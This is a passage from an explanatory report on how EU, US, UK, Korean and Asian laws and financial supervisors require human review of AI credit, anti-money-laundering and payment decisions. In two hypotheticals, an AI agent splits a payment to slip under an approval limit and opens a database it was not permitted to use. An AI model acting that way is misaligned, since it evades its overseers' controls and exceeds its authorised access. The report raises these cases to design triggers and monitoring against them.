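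The court didn't say how much reliance on a score is too much. Suppose 1,000 applicants score below a bank's cut-off and its loan officers refuse 990 of them. This looks much like the German case. If the officers refuse only 700 after reading payslips and bank statements, the bank has a better argument that the score didn't determine the decisions. The refusal rate alone isn't conclusive, since people with low scores may be less able to repay, so the bank also needs records of what its officers considered.

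How far the ruling reaches beyond credit agencies is less clear. On the day of the judgment, Hamburg's data protection commissioner pointed out that AI systems, like credit agencies, often do the preparatory work for decisions, according to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*. On this view, a model that drafts refusals for a loan officer to sign could itself be making the decisions. But the CJEU's argument about a gap depended on there being three parties. A bank that runs its own model can explain it, so a court might treat the officer's signature as the decision if the officer really decided.

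A 2025 CJEU judgment concerned Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which had assessed a customer for a mobile phone contract. The court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data in a way the customer can understand, and that a complex formula alone isn't enough.

### What counts as meaningful involvement?

*CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, an analysis by the barristers' chambers Cloisters, notes that the words "based solely on automated processing" have long worried lawyers. If any human involvement were enough, a bank could escape Article 22 by having a clerk click a button.

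The EU's data protection authorities rejected that reading in guidelines they endorsed in 2018. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data, and a token review doesn't count. The guidelines show how the authorities are likely to treat a bank's review, though they don't bind courts.

In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached a similar result outside finance, in a case about drivers whom Uber had deactivated after its software suspected them of fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their involvement was little more than symbolic and that the decisions were therefore still automated.

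California's regulations contain the most precise definition of human involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret the system's output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. Under the UK's new law, the test is whether there was "meaningful human involvement", and the extent of profiling is one factor in deciding this.

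A loan officer who sees only "high risk: refuse" would probably fail all these tests. So would one who can read the whole file but needs a manager's permission to overturn the model's refusal. Workload matters too, although none of the laws sets a minimum review time. If an officer has less than a minute for each refusal, the bank would struggle to show that the officer read the bank statements.

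Legal compliance is poor evidence that a review works, because none of these tests measures how many errors the reviewer catches. A competent officer with full authority and the complete file could satisfy the law and still catch only 41% of the model's mistakes, the average among the managers tested by Wiles and colleagues.

### A broader right for consumer borrowers

The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive goes further than Article 22 because it also covers partly automated decisions, so a bank can't avoid the right to human intervention by adding a loan officer. Article 18 of the directive, reproduced in Lawplayer's *Obligation to assess the creditworthiness of the consumer* (2023), gives consumers this right whenever the creditworthiness assessment "involves the use of automated processing of personal data".

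The consumer can ask for a clear explanation, give their own view, and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. When the bank refuses a loan, it must tell the consumer without delay that it used automated processing, that they have a right to a human assessment, and how to contest the result.

The directive doesn't define a proper review. An employee who only reruns the model on the same data will usually get the same result, without having considered the consumer's view. A useful review would start from the consumer's objection and re-examine the documents.

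Article 18 also requires lenders to verify the information behind the assessment, where necessary against independently verifiable documents. This applies to every application, but the article does not require a person to do it, so software could compare the stated income with a payslip.

The directive has applied since November 20, 2026, and covers loans of up to €100,000 with no minimum, including some "buy now, pay later" products, according to The Legal 500's *Consumer Credit Directive II (CCD2)* (2026). Consumers get these rights through national laws, and not every country had its law ready. Ireland's regulations took effect on the same day. The Dutch House of Representatives approved a bill on October 6, but it was still in the final stages of approval at the end of that month, according to Loyens & Loeff's *Status CCD II* (2026).

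### The AI Act's postponed rules

The EU's AI Act treats two kinds of financial AI as high-risk: systems that assess people's creditworthiness, and systems that assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. It exempts systems that detect financial fraud. Accounting tools such as invoice matchers aren't on the high-risk list, even when the payments are large.

Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that the people who oversee it can understand its limits, notice malfunctions, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name (text published by Mishcon de Reya).

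Article 26 requires the bank or insurer that uses the system to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*. Article 26 otherwise leaves the organisation free to arrange its own resources.

These duties apply to the system as a whole, so the Act doesn't require a person to approve each score. A bank could plausibly comply by monitoring results, reviewing a sample and letting staff override any score, unless the provider's instructions require more. The Act's one requirement that two people separately confirm a result applies to certain systems that identify people from biometric data, not to credit scoring.

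The AI Act's emphasis on awareness is a weak point. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers neglects the design and working conditions that cause automation bias, and that the awareness requirement is hard to enforce. In the European Commission's experiment with bankers and HR staff, a warning about discrimination did not make participants more sceptical, which supports this concern.

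Banks also have more time to comply. In July the EU postponed the high-risk rules for credit and insurance systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, partly because the technical standards were late, according to EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

The exemption for existing systems could matter more than the delay. The rules will cover a private bank's system that was in use before December 2, 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. A bank that introduces a scoring model in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design could stay outside the rules for years, while a bank that introduces the same model a month later has to comply at once. Banks that regularly retrain their models will have to judge when retraining becomes a significant change.

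The same regulation softened a duty that already applies. Companies no longer have to ensure that staff who use AI understand it sufficiently, but they must take measures to help staff develop that understanding. A bank that gives its reviewers no training would still have trouble showing that it complied.

### Accepting and refusing bank customers

The EU's 2024 anti-money-laundering regulation comes closest to requiring a person in every decision. Its Article 76 lets banks use automated processes and AI for decisions about customers, but makes some of those decisions "subject to meaningful human intervention to ensure the accuracy and appropriateness" of the result. The official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of its laws, lists these decisions:

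- entering into, refusing or maintaining a business relationship with a customer;
- carrying out or refusing an occasional transaction;
- increasing or decreasing the checks that the bank makes on a customer.

The customer can also obtain an explanation and challenge the decision, except where it concerns a report of suspicious activity. The regulation applies from July 10, 2027, except to football clubs and agents, which have until 2029.

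This rule covers favourable decisions as well as refusals, unlike Article 22 of the GDPR. If an online bank opened 3,000 accounts a day and a person spent ten minutes reviewing each, the bank would need 500 hours of review a day, or about 83 people working six hours each. Banks therefore have a strong reason to argue that a decision is "subject to" human intervention if staff could step in when a problem arises.

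The stated purpose makes that argument difficult, because a person who never sees a decision can hardly ensure that it is accurate. Sampling 5% of new accounts therefore probably isn't enough. A bank could still review simple cases much more quickly, because the article doesn't say how long or thorough the intervention must be. No court has interpreted the wording yet.

The list doesn't mention closing a money-laundering alert. If an AI system clears a possible sanctions match and the bank then accepts the applicant, the acceptance needs human intervention. The requirement is less clear if the system closes an alert about an existing customer. The bank could argue that it decided only about the alert, but a supervisor could argue that the bank had in effect decided to maintain the relationship. A bank that plans to automate closures should ask its supervisor before July 2027.

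Other articles apply whether a person or software closes the alert. The bank must assess suspicious transactions and record what it considered and concluded, even if it doesn't file a report, and must normally keep that record for five years. The bank's compliance officer must send any reports to the authorities. Banks that share information about risky customers may include AI-generated information only if the process had "adequate human oversight".

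US rules require a bank to name someone responsible for its anti-money-laundering programme and to report suspicious activity on time, but they don't require a person to close alerts.

### The executives who sign the accounts

Section 302 of the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act makes a listed company's chief executive and chief financial officer personally accountable for its financial reports. Both must sign a certification in each annual and quarterly report stating that they have reviewed the report, that to their knowledge it contains no material untruth, and that the accounts fairly present the company's position in all material respects.

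They also take responsibility for the company's internal controls. They certify that they have designed the controls so that important information reaches them, have evaluated how well the controls work, and have told the auditors and the audit committee about significant deficiencies and any fraud involving management. Under section 906 of the same Act, an officer who knowingly certifies a false report faces up to 10 years in prison, or up to 20 if the officer does so wilfully.

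The manufacturer's chief financial officer doesn't have to look at any of the 10,000 invoice matches before signing the certification. Section 302 doesn't specify how many anyone else must check, and neither does section 404, which requires management's yearly assessment. A well-designed sample or automated controls can support the certification.

But the officer can't shift responsibility for the controls to the AI. Suppose the head of accounts payable has reported that clerks catch only 10% of planted errors and that the resulting overpayments could be material. An officer who then certifies the controls without telling the auditors has a personal legal problem, whatever the software vendor promised.

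### Reasons instead of a reviewer in the United States

In the United States, no general federal law gives a rejected loan applicant the right to a human decision. The applicant's main protection is the right to know why the lender refused. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B, a lender generally must notify the applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them.

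The reasons in a lender's notice to a refused applicant must describe the factors the lender actually considered. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score or didn't meet internal standards isn't enough. This constrains the use of AI, because if a scoring model refuses an applicant and a language model then writes a plausible explanation, the notice may give the wrong reasons.

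The law doesn't require a person to write or check the notice. A lender would be wise to sample its notices to see whether they match the model's real reasons. But every rejected applicant is entitled to accurate reasons, so good results from a sample don't excuse a wrong notice outside it.

If the lender used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to name the agency that supplied the report, disclose any credit score it used, and tell the applicant about the right to a free copy of the report and to dispute errors. The notice must also state that the agency didn't make the decision. In the SCHUFA case, by contrast, the CJEU concluded that an agency's score is itself a decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

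Some states go further. California's rules cover technology that replaces human judgment in significant decisions, including lending. A business must let people opt out unless an exception applies, such as when it offers an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. Businesses that already use such technology must comply by January 1, 2027. The underlying privacy law exempts most data that lenders collect for personal loans because a federal law already covers it, so the rules are more likely to matter to someone seeking a small-business loan.

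Colorado passed a law in 2024 that covered lending and let rejected applicants appeal to a person where technically feasible. The legislature then postponed its start from February to June 2026 to allow time to rewrite it. A lender there should check the current text, because many summaries describe the original.

### The United Kingdom and South Korea

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with the looser Articles 22A to 22D, in force since February 5, 2026. A lender may now generally make fully automated decisions even if they fit none of the EU's exceptions. Strict limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health information.

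The safeguards are similar to the EU's. The lender must inform applicants about a significant automated decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. A British lender can therefore automate every refusal, but it can't have people review a monthly sample of refusals in place of giving each applicant the right to human intervention. The Act also lets the government specify in regulations when human involvement is or isn't meaningful.

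South Korea regulates the AI system more than the individual decision. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, counts AI used for loan screening as "high-impact" if it could significantly affect people's rights. The business must have people manage and supervise the system. It must also explain the system's results as far as technically possible and keep records. Like the EU's AI Act, the law does not require a person to approve each loan, so supervision could include sampling. The government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

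A separate South Korean data protection law lets people ask for an explanation of a fully automated decision and, in some cases, refuse the decision. A Korean lender whose staff review only a sample of its automated loan decisions therefore still has to deal with individual objections.

### One refused loan in Dublin and Ohio

Suppose a woman applies to an online bank for a €12,000 car loan. The bank's model rejects her application within seconds, mainly because a credit agency still lists a debt she repaid last year. The table shows what happens next if she lives in Dublin and what would happen with an equivalent loan in Ohio.

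| Step | Dublin | Ohio |
|---|---|---|
| May the model refuse her alone? | Only under one of the exceptions in Article 22 | Yes |
| What must the bank tell her? | That it refused her, that it used automated processing, and how to get a human assessment | The specific reasons, or how to get them, plus details of the credit agency |
| Can she insist on a person at the bank? | Yes | No |
| How can she correct the mistake? | Show the bank proof of repayment and ask for a review, or ask the agency to correct its data | Dispute the debt with the agency, then apply again |

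In Dublin, the bank first has to justify the automation. It might argue that the contract requires an instant decision, but that is disputable because a person could have made the decision more slowly. Explicit consent is a clearer exception if the applicant has a genuine choice. The credit agency may need its own exception if the bank relies heavily on the agency's score. The AI Act's oversight rules don't help the applicant yet.

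In Ohio, the notice should lead her to the old debt. The agency then usually has 30 days to investigate, but the law doesn't require a person to do it. If the agency corrects the record, she must still persuade a lender to reconsider her. She could get the loan in either place, but in Dublin she can put her case directly to someone at the bank.

The European right to human review helps only people who use it. Suppose a bank rejects 10,000 loan applicants in a year, 300 of them wrongly. If 4% of rejected applicants ask for a review, and the wrongly rejected are no more likely to ask than the others, loan officers see only 12 of the 300 mistakes. Even if the wrongly rejected ask at five times that rate, the officers see only 60, and 240 people still go without a loan they should have got. The bank should therefore also review a random sample of rejections, although doing so doesn't satisfy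 Article 22.

### Does any of these laws require full re-performance?

None of these laws requires a person to redo all of an AI system's work. The EU's anti-money-laundering regulation comes closest, since it appears to require a person to intervene meaningfully in each listed decision about a customer. But the person can do so by examining the AI's evidence and conclusion, without repeating the whole assessment from the source records. The review under the Consumer Credit Directive may amount to re-performance, but only for applicants who request it.

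The gap between law and practice is wider in financial reporting. No law in the table would require anyone to look at a particular invoice. If the manufacturer re-performs all 10,000 matches, it does so because of the risk or because it has no better evidence to give its auditor.

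## What do financial supervisors expect where the law sets no level of review?

Most of a bank's AI outputs fall outside the statutes in the previous section, but its supervisor can still ask who checked them and why that was enough. Supervisors have mostly issued non-binding guidance that firms should match human oversight to risk. They rarely give numerical levels of review, so a bank has to set its own and be able to defend them.

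### The FSB's final guidance on AI agents

The FSB published the final version of its sound practices on October 15, 2026, four months after the consultation draft. FSB publications are not legally binding, and in the draft it called the twelve practices a menu rather than an international standard. But its members are national authorities, so a bank's own supervisor may later use the FSB's wording in what it asks of the bank.

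CNA reports that the FSB strengthened its recommendations on AI agents, citing responses to the draft, growing interest among financial firms and the particular risks of agents. The FSB calls for more intensive oversight of higher-risk uses, and it now also wants firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a person for approval. According to InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), a Greek news report, the intensity of oversight should depend on the materiality and risk of the use and on how autonomous, complex and explainable the AI is.

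A trigger is a condition the firm writes down in advance that stops the agent when it is met. Unlike a confidence threshold, it can work even when the agent's confidence is high. In its June draft, the FSB suggested human approval, or authorisation by two people, for transactions above a certain value, which it did not specify. It also suggested approval for high-risk actions and for steps outside the scope that people had originally given the agent. A stricter option in the draft was to keep agents out of payment systems, so that a person has to execute each payment.

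A trigger based on payment value is the easiest to write and probably the easiest to get around. Suppose an agent must ask before paying more than $25,000, and its goal is to pay every bill by its due date. Even if no one told it to evade the limit, it could pay a $60,000 bill in three parts of $20,000 without asking. A trigger based on the day's total for each payee would catch this, and the company should enforce it in the payment software rather than in the agent's instructions.

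The FSB's draft guidance suggested adapting human resources controls so that firms treat AI agents as "synthetic employees". The FSB dropped this idea from the final guidance and warned firms that agents don't reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

The change is an improvement. A manager who has seen a new clerk handle small payments well for six months has some reason to trust the clerk with larger ones. The same record is weaker evidence about an agent, because its behaviour can change suddenly. The FSB notes that agents' actions and capabilities can change when they get new tools or prompts, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026). In an experiment by Wiles and colleagues, some managers also caught fewer errors when they believed that an "AI employee" had written the documents.

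A firm should revisit its triggers for human review whenever it gives an agent a new tool. If an agent that could only read supplier records becomes able to edit them, a limit on payment size won't stop it from changing a supplier's bank account. The firm needs a new trigger for that action.

### What the industry objected to

In a letter on the June draft, the Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026), which represents large banks and other market participants, supported the practices in general but did not want supervisors to turn them into detailed requirements. It asked the FSB to present its case studies and lists of controls as optional examples, and to avoid wording that could imply human oversight "in all circumstances".

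The association argued that, for lower-risk and internal uses, automated controls, alerts, comparisons with other models and independent testing may work better than manual reviews that add nothing. It also wanted business units to be able to test and monitor low-risk tools themselves, without the separate risk function that usually checks their work.

The first part of this argument is sound. Reviews that cost more than they save waste money, and having to do thousands of them tends to make reviewers careless. Letting business units check themselves is riskier, because the unit that wants the tool would then decide both whether it is low-risk and whether it works.

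Almost everything in this kind of guidance depends on materiality, which the FSB's draft did not define in its glossary. GFMA agreed with leaving out fixed thresholds and said that firms are best placed to develop their own way of assessing materiality. Firms do know their systems best, but they also save money by rating a use as immaterial, so someone who doesn't benefit from the saving should approve the rating.

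On two points the association was at least as demanding as the regulators. It said oversight should be judged by whether it works in practice, not by whether a review step formally exists. It also said approval before launch isn't enough for agents whose capabilities can change afterwards, and asked the FSB to cover continuous monitoring of deployed agents.

The FSB removed the "synthetic employees" idea, which GFMA had opposed, but did not soften its position on higher-risk uses. Asking firms to set their own triggers is a reasonable compromise between the two sides, because firms can choose the conditions but have to consider what they should be.

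### The gap in the US model-risk guidance

US bank supervisors have long had guidance on model risk, the danger that a bank relies on a faulty model or misuses a model. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) replaced the main document, which dated from 2011, according to *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker. The new guidance does not cover generative and agentic AI because the agencies considered them "novel and rapidly evolving".

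A bank could therefore look up how supervisors expected it to manage a conventional credit-scoring model, but the new guidance didn't apply if the bank used a language model to write the credit memo.

Despite the exclusion, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said on May 1 that she expected other risk-management and governance practices to support banks' adoption of generative and agentic AI, according to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*. In the April bulletin, OCC (2026) announced that the agencies would ask for information on how banks manage model risk, particularly for these kinds of AI. Neither statement specified how much of an agent's work a person should check.

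### The OCC's framework for "Super Intelligence"

The OCC partly addressed the lack of a legally set level of review on November 4, when its bulletin *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced a framework to help OCC examiners evaluate how banks use AI in their normal business.

The OCC uses "Super Intelligence", or SI, for everything that federal law previously called artificial intelligence, together with the "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities" of the technology. It took the term from an executive order of October 2. The name is misleading because superintelligence usually means AI far more capable than people, while the OCC's term also covers a tool that matches invoices.

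The OCC's supervisory framework for "super intelligence" creates no new requirements. It covers national banks, federal savings associations and the federal branches and agencies of foreign banks, according to Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026). Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) notes that the OCC doesn't expect those banks to assess themselves against it. The framework mostly describes what a bank "may" document or "could" consider, according to Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026).

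A bank would still be unwise to ignore the framework. Examiners can't cite a bank for breaching it, but they may refer to it when they evaluate the bank's AI under existing standards. If they use it to find a weakness, they can object to that weakness under the ordinary rules on, say, operational risk.

The main principle in OCC (2026) is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

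The OCC also suggests that a bank write down the purpose of each system before using it. The statement may separate, in testable terms, what the system can do alone from what needs review or approval. For example, a tester can check whether an agent follows the rule "The agent may pay bills of up to $25,000 to accounts the customer has paid before," but "The agent assists with payments" is too vague to test.

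According to Mayer Brown, the OCC says a bank may treat a system acting outside its approved purpose as a control failure, even when the result looks reasonable. This is stricter than most of the reviews described so far, which compare an output with the right answer. For example, an agent might make a correct payment but use a customer database it had no permission to open. A reviewer who looked only at the payment would pass it, so someone has to check the agent's log to find the violation.

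### Four tiers, and a circular definition

The OCC illustrates its principle with four risk tiers:

- Tier 1, called critical, covers partly or fully autonomous uses with a high impact on consumers or the bank's finances. The OCC's example is a system that makes credit decisions in real time.
- Tier 2, called high, includes AI that assists with underwriting and agents that start communications with customers.
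- Tier 3 covers uses with less risk than these but more than Tier 4.
- Tier 4 covers tools that people fully control and that expose no sensitive data.

The examples in the first two tiers come from Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026). The factors behind the tiers resemble those in the earlier section on choosing what to review, with two additions. The first is whether the bank can trace an output to a reason that would satisfy its legal duties, such as explaining why it refused a loan. The second is whether the system comes from the bank or a vendor, according to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* (2026).

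The OCC sets no mandatory scoring formula and assigns no fixed controls to any tier. It does not, for example, require a bank to review 10% of outputs in Tier 2. Elggren and colleagues, by contrast, list possible controls for each of their tiers.

The OCC says a system's tier may depend on the consequences, how much agency the bank transfers to the system, and the degree of human oversight. One difficulty is that the tier is also supposed to help determine how much oversight the system needs.

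Suppose a bank's model decides on loans by itself, which puts it in Tier 1. The bank then has a loan officer confirm each decision and reclassifies the system as assisted underwriting, in Tier 2. The lower tier is justified if the officer studies the files and overturns bad decisions. But if the officer confirms 200 decisions an hour, the model is still making them, and the bank has relaxed its other controls on the basis of a cursory review.

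A bank can avoid this by rating each system twice, first as if nobody reviewed the output and then with credit for the review, limited to what the measured catch rate supports. If an officer catches only 10% of planted errors, the review shouldn't move the system down a tier.

### What the reviewer needs

According to National Law Review, the OCC distinguishes between two kinds of human oversight. With a human in the loop, a person reviews and approves an output or action before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system acts on its own while a person actively monitors it and can intervene in practice. The choice should depend on how autonomous the system is, the consequences of its actions and whether the bank can reverse them.

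Other organisations use the same terms differently, which can cause trouble when a bank describes its controls to an examiner.

| | Human in the loop | Human on the loop |
|---|---|---|
| OCC framework | A person approves before the output takes effect | A person actively monitors and can intervene in practice |
| FSB's June draft | A person approves every decision | A person steps in periodically or only when necessary |
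| COSO's guidance | Anything from redoing all the work to sampling exceptions | Not one of its five approaches |

A company that reviews a quarter of its exceptions each month has a human in the loop under COSO's definition. The OCC's definition covers only the items held until the reviewer checks them. A monthly check might count as periodic intervention under the FSB's draft, but would be hard to describe as active monitoring.

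The OCC expects reviewers to have the expertise, information, authority and capacity they need to evaluate the system's actions and to reject, change or stop them. It warns that an approval that amounts to little more than clicking a button may not provide meaningful oversight. The evidence in the earlier section on catch rates supports this warning.

Capacity is the easiest condition for banks to check and the one they are most likely to fail. Reviewers who receive far more approvals than they have time to check don't meet it, whatever their expertise and authority.

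In its June draft, the FSB also suggested rewarding reviewers for the quality of their decisions, having systems monitored by staff who did not design them, and investigating reviewers who always approve what an agent recommends. Planting errors in the agent's output is a better test of reviewers than their approval rate, because a careful reviewer of a very accurate agent would also approve almost everything.

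A person on the loop also needs time to act. If an agent sends money within a second, the person monitoring it can't stop the payment, so the bank has to slow the agent down or limit what it can do. The OCC suggests circuit breakers, which halt a system when something looks wrong, as well as limits on how fast it can act, restricted permissions and fallback procedures. Banks need these controls because a system can do harm even when it is technically running normally.

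Sampling also can't identify every customer affected by a failure. If an AI system harms customers, the OCC says the bank may identify everyone affected, assess the harm to each person and have someone independently verify that it has put things right. A random sample can reveal that an agent has been quoting the wrong fee, but the bank needs complete logs to find out which of 40,000 customers heard it, even if people review only 1% of those logs.

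### Singapore, Hong Kong, the UK and FINRA

In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial supervisor, proposed guidelines on AI risk management for all financial institutions. Each firm would keep an inventory of its AI and rate each use by its impact, its complexity and how much the firm relies on it. The firm would then apply controls, including human oversight, in proportion to that rating. MAS guidelines aren't law, but MAS can consider how well a firm follows them when it assesses the firm's risk. MAS may have published a later text, so a bank would need to check before relying on the proposal.

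Rating reliance separately from complexity is useful because one department may rely on the same model much more than another. The model may close cases by itself in one department and only suggest answers to an analyst in the other.

Hong Kong has been more specific about when a person must be involved. In a circular of August 2024, the HKMA told banks to keep a human in the loop during the early stage of using generative AI with customers, to retain control and make sure the outputs are accurate and not misleading. The wording suggests that a bank may relax the review later, once it has evidence that the system works. This resembles Dodge's plan, but the HKMA didn't say how many consecutive correct outputs are enough.

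Since November 2024, Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission has treated the use of language models for investment recommendations, advice or research as high-risk. It expects a person to check the output for factual accuracy before it reaches the user, so a firm can't instead review a sample afterwards.

The UK's financial regulators rely mostly on existing rules. The FCA said in 2025 that it did not plan extra regulations for AI. Firms must meet its general duties, such as delivering good outcomes for retail customers, and a named senior manager is accountable for each main area of the business. Since May 2024, the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks' financial soundness, has applied model-risk principles to banks that use their own models to calculate capital. Those banks should rate their models by risk and validate them accordingly. Neither approach specifies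 when a person must approve an AI output.

This gives British firms the most freedom, but it makes the senior manager's job the hardest, because if an AI system harms customers, the manager has to show that the controls were reasonable without citing a rule that the firm followed.

FINRA, which oversees US securities brokers, also applies its existing rules to AI. In its 2026 annual oversight report, published in December 2025, it discussed AI agents that act without human validation and approval, and suggested that firms consider where to put a human in the loop. It also described regular checks of model outputs for errors and bias, with logs of prompts, outputs and model versions.

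FINRA has the clearest position on sampling, which predates generative AI. Its Rule 3110 requires a qualified supervisor to review a firm's securities transactions, but the firm doesn't have to examine each one in detail if it has a reasonably designed, risk-based system that focuses review on the most likely and most serious violations. The rule binds brokers and gives them a stronger basis for selective review than most banks have, though a firm still has to show that its selection method works.

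### The positions compared

The last column partly reflects what the wording implies, because few supervisors discuss sampling directly.

| Source | Status | When a person must approve | Is sampling or later review acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSB, October 2026 | Non-binding international guidance | When the firm's own risk-based triggers are met | Yes for lower-risk uses; the June draft included spot-checks of generative AI output |
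| US model-risk guidance, April 2026 | Non-binding; excludes generative and agentic AI | Not covered for these systems | Not covered for these systems |
| OCC framework, November 2026 | Resource for examiners; no new requirements | No fixed point; more direct oversight as consequences grow | Left to judgement, with no fixed controls for any tier |
| MAS, November 2025 | Proposed guidelines | No fixed point; depends on the firm's risk rating | Probably, for less material uses |
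| HKMA, August 2024 | Supervisory circular | In the early stage of generative AI for customers | Probably not at first; possibly later |
| Hong Kong securities regulator, November 2024 | Supervisory circular | Before investment advice or research from a language model reaches the user | Not as a substitute for that review |
| UK regulators | Existing rules and supervisory expectations | No AI-specific point | Yes, if the firm can justify it |
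| FINRA | Binding supervision rule, plus non-binding comments on AI | No AI-specific point | Yes, with a reasonably designed risk-based system |

None of them gives a sample size or a minimum catch rate.

### One agent that pays bills

Suppose a US national bank launches an AI agent that pays business customers' bills. It handles 2,000 payments a day. Of these, 120 are for more than $25,000, and another 40 go to accounts the customer has never paid.

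If a person spent five minutes on every payment, the reviews would take 167 hours a day, which would require 28 people reviewing for six hours each. When only a payment's value or a new account triggers a review, people review 160 payments in a little over 13 hours, which three people can do. The bank also adds up each day's payments to the same payee so that the agent can't avoid the limit by splitting a bill.

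The other 1,840 payments go out without approval. Greenberg Traurig lists payment agents among the higher-consequence uses that may get closer attention from examiners, and this agent fits the Tier 1 description. It still fits with three reviewers in place, because more than nine in ten payments never reach them.

For those payments, the bank has a person on the loop who monitors the agent. Suppose the bank caps their total at $600,000 an hour, and the monitor needs half an hour to notice a fault and stop the agent. Up to $300,000 could then leave the bank in error. If the bank holds each payment for an hour before releasing it, the monitor has time to stop the wrong ones, provided an alert appears soon after the fault begins. For most bills, an hour's delay does the customer no harm.

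Reviewing a random sample the next morning is still useful because it shows whether the triggers miss a type of error, such as small payments to the wrong supplier. But the review may come too late to recover the money, so it can't replace the hold.

In Hong Kong, the HKMA's circular would probably lead a bank to have people approve many more of the payments at launch if the agent uses generative AI. Under Singapore's proposed guidelines, the bank's own rating would determine the level of review. In the UK, the responsible senior manager would have to be able to explain why $25,000 was the right limit. Other banks' use of the same limit would be a poor justification, because a $20,000 error could ruin a small business.

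### One tool that drafts internal memos

Suppose the same bank gives its staff a tool that drafts internal memos from published regulations. The tool fits Tier 4 because it can't send anything, change any record or access customer data. The employee who asked for a draft reads it before using it, so a separate reviewer for every memo would add cost with little benefit. Occasional spot-checks and automated monitoring, as GFMA recommends for such tools, are enough under any of the positions above.

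The OCC discloses that it too used AI to help prepare the framework, and that a human reviewed, edited and approved the content. By the OCC's own standard, this disclosure is weak evidence of a good review because it omits what the person checked. It may be enough, though, for a document that can be corrected in the next version.

The rating depends on the tool staying within those limits. If the bank connects it to customer files to draft money-laundering reports, it no longer fits Tier 4, even though an analyst still controls every word. If an employee pastes its summary of overdraft fees into an email to a customer, an invented fee could breach consumer law. The OCC notes that a use approved for internal research may need more review before it reaches customers or affects decisions.

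Checking the drafts for mistakes won't reveal either change. For a low-risk tool, the more useful spot-check is to pick 20 drafts a month and find out where they went.
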